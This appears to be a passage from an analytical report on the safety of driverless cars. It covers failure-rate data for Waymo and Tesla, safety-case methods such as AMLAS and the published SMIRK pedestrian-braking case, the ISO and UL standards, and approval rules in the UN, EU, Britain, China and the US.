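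### Missing rates and missing causes

The failure rate in work zones is the share of closures that the cars handled wrongly. It cannot be calculated from the number of incidents and the size of the fleet, and Waymo has not published how many closures its cars passed. The 11 entries between 1 October and 9 November would be a failure rate of 1.1% if the cars passed 1,000 closures in that time, but 0.011% if they passed 100,000. A failure rate cannot be calculated from the nine Tesla crashes either, because the number of miles that FSD drove in glare, fog and dust is not public. The number of reports could rise even as a fleet gets safer, if it drives much more.

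The known incidents are also not a random sample, because public counts depend partly on how many people were watching. NHTSA opened its first investigation into Waymo and school buses after a media report of one car passing in front of a bus, and video of the traffic break spread widely before the DMV's order became public. A car that passes a stopped bus on an empty street may leave no record outside Waymo's own logs, which are much fuller than the public record.

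These cases show that a fleet with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers can repeatedly fail at tasks that most people find easy. Human drivers also enter closed lanes and pass school buses, but there is no comparable count for them, so the cases can't show that Waymo's cars are worse than people at either task.

The records are weakest on internal causes. The NTSB could reconstruct each label in the Uber crash because it had the car's logs and Uber's cooperation. Waymo's filings summarise more than a dozen entries in two paragraphs. Because the June report uses "and/or", it is unclear whether the seven Bay Area cars failed in recognition, response or both. The phrase Wilkins quotes about the November entries, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, also combines the two.

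The filings also do not describe the training data, so they cannot establish that dataset shift caused any of these failures. Dataset shift is a plausible explanation for the failures involving ramp signs in Phoenix and police on Interstate 280, since both are rare in ordinary driving. But a planner with badly chosen priorities could drive between cones even if they looked exactly like those in its training data. To determine whether dataset shift or the planner caused a failure, an investigator would have to rerun the planner on the car's logs with the correct labels.

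## Safety cases, standards and approval rules

Developers of driverless cars can't rely on one kind of evidence to show that their cars are safe. They can't log enough miles to measure the death rate until after deployment, benchmark scores don't measure how often a car will fail on the road, and a simulator may differ from the street in ways that affect a neural network's predictions. Developers therefore combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. New United Nations rules require a safety case for approval, but American federal law does not.

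### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with one broad claim and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each of them. For freeway driving, it might look like this:

- Top claim: the car is acceptably safe on Phoenix freeways in dry weather.
- Supporting claim: it recognises closed lanes. Evidence: results on labelled recordings of closures.
- Supporting claim: it stays out of closed lanes even while avoiding another hazard. Evidence: closed-loop simulation and track tests.
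- Supporting claim: it notices rain and fog early enough to leave the freeway. Evidence: tests of its weather detection.
- Supporting claim: the company finds and corrects the failures that remain. Evidence: fleet logs and audit reports.

The argument is the reasoning for why the four supporting claims are enough to establish the top one, including explicit assumptions, such as that the recordings resemble the closures the car will meet. This layout makes gaps easier to find. For example, an excellent cone detector supports the claim about recognising closures but not the claim about avoiding other hazards, and Waymo's cars in the Bay Area may have failed at either task.

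A safety case that depends on many claims can be much less certain than any one of them. When engineers are 95% confident in each of ten claims, the chance that all ten are true is about 60% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 50% if they are not.

Hodge and colleagues stress that developers must maintain a safety case as long as the system is in use, because the environment keeps changing. If logs show that a car has violated a requirement, part of the case no longer holds. A convincing case can also supply the prior confidence needed for conservative Bayesian inference.

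### The six stages of AMLAS

Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a neural network. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, summarise its six stages, which together produce 34 documents:

1. Scoping: engineers take the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and work out which of them depend on the network.
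2. Requirements: they turn these into measurable targets for the network, such as a maximum miss rate within 50 metres.
3. Data: they specify what the data must contain and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Training: they train the network and check it on the internal test set.
5. Verification: they test it on data that had no influence on training.
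6. Deployment: they install the network in the full system and test that system in its operational design domain.

Every stage after scoping ends with its own short argument, and after a failure the team returns to an earlier stage. Hodge and colleagues add that people who did not develop the network should verify it.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. Borg and colleagues, Swedish researchers and engineers, built one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator, and published it with the code and data. SMIRK assists a human driver. Its operational design domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres per hour, with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian.

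When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an anomaly detector checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs objects like those in the training data well and others badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the object is out-of-distribution. SMIRK brakes only if the object looks like a pedestrian and resembles the training data.

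SMIRK does not brake for unfamiliar objects. Its developers reasoned that a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system misses, but can do nothing about a needless emergency stop. That makes sense for driver assistance but not for a driverless car, which has no driver to brake when the system misses someone.

The results below come from 208,884 verification images. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network led the testing.

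| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The percentages in the first two rows are shares of all images in range, including the few without a pedestrian.)

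The network alone produced too many false detections, about half of them on test pyramids that the team had sent across the road. The anomaly detector rejected all the pyramids, which brought false detections well below the limit, but it also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927.

Nearly all of the additional misses involved a male construction worker, for whom misses rose from 54 to 2,600. The training data contained only three simulated people: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in a business suit. The verification data contained the construction worker, a businesswoman and a child. These three walked through the same scripted scenarios, which implies that SMIRK missed the worker in 8 to 9% of the images in which he was within 50 metres. That is above the 7% limit, although the average of 3.2% is below it.

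Borg and colleagues analysed children separately because the network performed worst on them, and found that SMIRK met its requirements for children. They did not publish the same analysis for the worker. The anomaly detector correctly flagged him as unlike the training data, but it was a mistake to treat an unfamiliar person as something the car need not brake for. SMIRK also keeps ignoring any object it has rejected once, so one wrong rejection can prevent braking for the rest of the encounter.

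The written requirement on consecutive frames allows two or more misses in only 1% of five-frame sequences, but the team tested against a limit of 3%. SMIRK's result of 2.3% therefore passed the test but did not meet the written requirement. Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK would have met both limits.

In the final stage, SMIRK drove 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 25 slightly altered copies. It began braking in all 50, and in the original 25 it avoided all but two collisions. Even if the runs were a random sample, 50 successes would show only that SMIRK fails to brake in less than about 6% of such scenarios.

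Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, so the network has been exposed to very few things other than pedestrians. The 93% target came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from a calculation of how many injuries would be acceptable. The partner companies were so worried about liability that the project removed most of the record of who did what. A real safety case needs that record, because somebody has to answer for each claim.

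The case is still valuable because outsiders can recalculate the worker's miss rate from its published tables, which they cannot do for a commercial system whose case is confidential.

### What the standards require

AMLAS is a voluntary method. Industry standards define what a carmaker should be able to demonstrate. Four matter most for neural networks in driverless cars, and each addresses a problem that earlier standards left unsolved.

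ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers harm from faults, such as a broken sensor, a memory error or a software bug. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. Higher grades require stricter development. But a network that misses a pedestrian in low sun may be working as designed, in which case the miss isn't a fault of the kind the standard covers.

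ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a fault in the system. Abrecht and colleagues explain its reasoning with a road sign that requires drivers to stop but was missing from the training data. This weakness has no effect until the car meets such a sign, when the network may misread it and the car may drive on. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also requires stopping, no harm follows. Under the standard, engineers test known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and estimate whether the risk from those still undiscovered is acceptable. After release, they must monitor the cars to check that estimate. Borg and colleagues note that the standard leaves each company to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is enough.

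ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers at Qualcomm, apply it to datasets, treating each one as a safety-critical part with its own life cycle, from collection and labelling to maintenance. They turn general aims such as completeness into measurable requirements and trace each requirement back to a safety goal. For example, the goal of not hitting road workers could lead to a minimum number of labelled examples of workers at night and a maximum rate of labelling errors.

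UL 4600, first published in 2020, is a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires an independently assessed safety case and lists many hazards and pitfalls that the case must consider. It also requires companies to track indicators that would reveal a false claim in the case, such as how often a car detects a pedestrian later than the case assumed. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate, so a company can follow it and still choose a poor definition of "acceptably safe".

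### How Waymo decides to release software

Waymo's 2020 paper on its safety methods divides the work into hardware, driving behaviour, and operations such as remote assistance and incident handling. A later Waymo paper, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), describes the decision to release new software as an assessment of the risk that would remain after deployment. Senior staff make the decision after reviewing evidence that includes conventional hazard analysis, collision-avoidance tests, crash risk predicted from simulation, and reports from cars already in service.

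This process is sensible because each kind of evidence can reveal problems that the others miss. But the people who decide whether to release an update work for the company that benefits from the release. Waymo publishes its methods and crash counts but not the full safety case for each version, so outsiders can't tell what its engineers predicted about closed freeway lanes before the 6 November update, or how wrong that prediction was.

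### Criteria for acceptable risk

A safety case needs a definition of "acceptably safe". The simplest is that the cars cause less harm than average human drivers. The EU's rule for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), comes close to this by defining unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. The goal of the ISO standards is also the absence of unreasonable risk, but they define this as risk that society would find unacceptable, and they give no number.

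British law compares automated vehicles with careful and competent drivers. This standard is stricter than a comparison with average drivers, but harder to apply because nobody knows how many miles careful and competent drivers travel.

An even stricter requirement is that no group of people and no situation should become more dangerous. The hypothetical car in the earlier example would pass a test based on the average but fail this one, because in work zones it failed twice as often as human drivers.

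Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the writing of UL 4600, has long objected to relying on average risk. A low average can hide a transfer of risk to people who gain nothing from the service, such as road workers. It also does not excuse behaviour that would be negligent in a human driver. A person who drives past a stopped school bus can't defend doing so by citing a low lifetime crash rate. And when a company first deploys its cars, nobody knows their average death rate.

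The usual reply is that delay leads to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands over several decades. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads. By a rough calculation, if driverless cars did a tenth of the driving with a death rate 20% lower, about 800 fewer people would die each year, so a two-year delay would result in about 1,600 more deaths.

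This reply is right about the harm of delay, but it leaves out an option between deploying everywhere and not deploying. Companies can keep the cars out of conditions they handle badly. If the hypothetical cars do all the ordinary driving and people drive in work zones, failures fall to about 6 per million encounters, compared with 11 if the cars drive everywhere and 25 if people do. California takes the same approach by banning Waymo from driving on freeways while allowing its city service to continue.

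The conflict is harder to avoid when the weakness concerns something a car will inevitably encounter, such as children. The number of lives saved should then weigh heavily, but only if the evidence for the lower average is sound.

Nobody could prove that no situation has become worse, because each rare condition would need its own long test. Safe cars could also fail by chance. Suppose regulators compare cars with human drivers in 20 conditions and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in each. Cars exactly as safe as humans in all 20 would still look significantly worse in at least one 64% of the time. The criterion is more useful as a reason to investigate each bad result than as a pass mark.

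### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), automated systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety, monitor their vehicles in service and record safety-relevant data.

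The forum adopted two texts with different legal effects. One is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China. It changes a country's law only when that country acts on it. The other, draft UN Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. Under a United Nations (2026) notice, members have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. It cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

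*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as the centre of the January draft of the global regulation. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible, and regulators can demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. The draft sets qualitative performance requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but no maximum crash rate or miss rate.

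A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits neural networks, because developers can tune a network to pass a fixed set of tests without making it much safer in other situations. But it also makes approval depend on how well officials can judge a long technical argument. The official guidance on how to do so was still a draft in the spring, with a new version due in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this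 technology".

### The European Union

In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The 2022 regulation already requires most of what the UN rules do. The manufacturer submits a documented safety argument, and the authority audits the company's safety management, makes spot checks and can test any requirement itself. After approval, the manufacturer must report on how the vehicles perform. Member states can still regulate where and how the vehicles operate.

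The regulation is more specific than the UN texts. A vehicle travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at walking pace. It must respond properly to roadworks and police officers. It must also recognise rain, snow, fog and poor light, and stop safely when it reaches the limits of its operational design domain.

A footnote suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may use other measures. At an average of 25 miles per hour, this is a little over a third of the American death rate in 2013. Demonstrating that a vehicle meets the target would take 30 million hours without a death, by the zero-failure bound. The EU limits each type of driverless vehicle to 1,500 new registrations a year, and a fleet of 1,500 vehicles driving 12 hours a day would need about four and a half years to cover those hours.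 The authorities must therefore approve vehicles mainly on other evidence, though the registration limit also restricts the harm if that evidence is wrong.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) describes lifting the limit first for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. This is cautious because a car at that speed can usually stop within a few metres of detecting a problem.

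### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the government must monitor how these vehicles perform. Much of the detail, including what evidence companies must submit, depends on further regulations. The government has planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027 and to permit pilot taxi services before then.

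China helped draft the UN rules. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), its industry ministry is also preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. In the meantime, companies operate under pilot programmes and local permits.

### The United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal safety standards cover parts such as brakes and airbags, but none covers how well an automated system drives. NHTSA can seek a recall after a defect appears, but it does not approve a driverless car in advance. In its *Notice and Request for Comment*, NHTSA asked for public comments on the UN draft, partly to consider what the draft could mean for American rules. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the draft into law, though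 the draft may influence what regulators regard as good evidence. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace the mixture of state rules with a federal framework.

For now, states decide whether driverless cars may operate. California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, and it can suspend or restrict them. Its Department of Motor Vehicles published draft rules in 2025 that include a safety case requirement. Texas began requiring state authorisation in 2026 but relies largely on companies' own statements that they meet its conditions.

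| | Safety case | Outside audit | Monitoring in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules of 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU | Yes, as a documented safety argument | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | Depends on regulations in preparation | Depends on regulations in preparation | Yes |
| China | National standards in preparation | National standards in preparation | National standards in preparation |
| US federal law | No | No | Crash reports only |

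### Approving software that keeps changing

Waymo can send new driving software to its whole American fleet without asking NHTSA first. An EU manufacturer must follow UN Regulation 156, under which an authority checks the company's process for making updates. If an update affects approved characteristics, the manufacturer must get the approval extended before releasing it. China requires carmakers to notify the government before sending out updates.

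Requiring prior approval for Waymo's work-zone updates could have delayed a real improvement, since the June software reached every driverless car within two weeks. But an outside reviewer might have asked whether the November update worked on layouts other than the ones that had prompted it. A regulator can partly avoid this conflict by requiring the company to keep its cars out of the affected conditions during the review.

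The EU regulation also requires each vehicle to record which software version was running when it had a collision, an emergency manoeuvre or a failure. If an authority also had the mileage of each version, it could use these records to calculate a crash rate for each one instead of a single average over several years of software.

### Does the data represent the road?

Every safety case for a neural network includes the claim that the data represents the conditions the car will meet. If that claim is false, good test results support the wrong conclusion. Abrecht and colleagues write that there will always be a gap between the sampled data and the operational design domain.

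Even a small gap in test data can undermine a claim that failures are very rare. Suppose a car fails less than once in a million encounters of the kinds its test data covers, but the data leaves out 0.1% of real encounters. If the car failed in all of those, its overall failure rate would be about one in 1,000. For the tests alone to guarantee a rate of one in a million, the data would have to leave out less than one in a million real encounters.

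SMIRK's data requirements show how a team can check a dataset's coverage and still leave a gap in the training data. One required the data to include every type of pedestrian in the operational design domain. The full collection of eight pedestrian figures met this requirement, but the three used for training did not.

A checklist also covers only the conditions somebody thought to list. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much is missing, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. Suppose engineers sort a million encounters into kinds and find 500 kinds that occurred only once. About one in 2,000 further encounters will then be of a new kind. If the car fails in 1% of those, new kinds alone cause five failures per million encounters, five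 times the target in the example.

The estimate depends on how finely the engineers divide encounters into kinds, and it assumes that future driving comes from the same distribution as the million encounters. A company can therefore use it to detect that its data is incomplete for the conditions in which it already drives, but not to show that the data is adequate for a new city or a first winter with snow.

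In-service monitoring is the main safeguard against situations missing from the data, which is why ISO 21448 and the UN rules both require it. But monitoring leads to a corrected safety case only when somebody notices the failure, so a company also has to look for missed objects in uneventful driving by comparing sensor outputs and labelling random samples.
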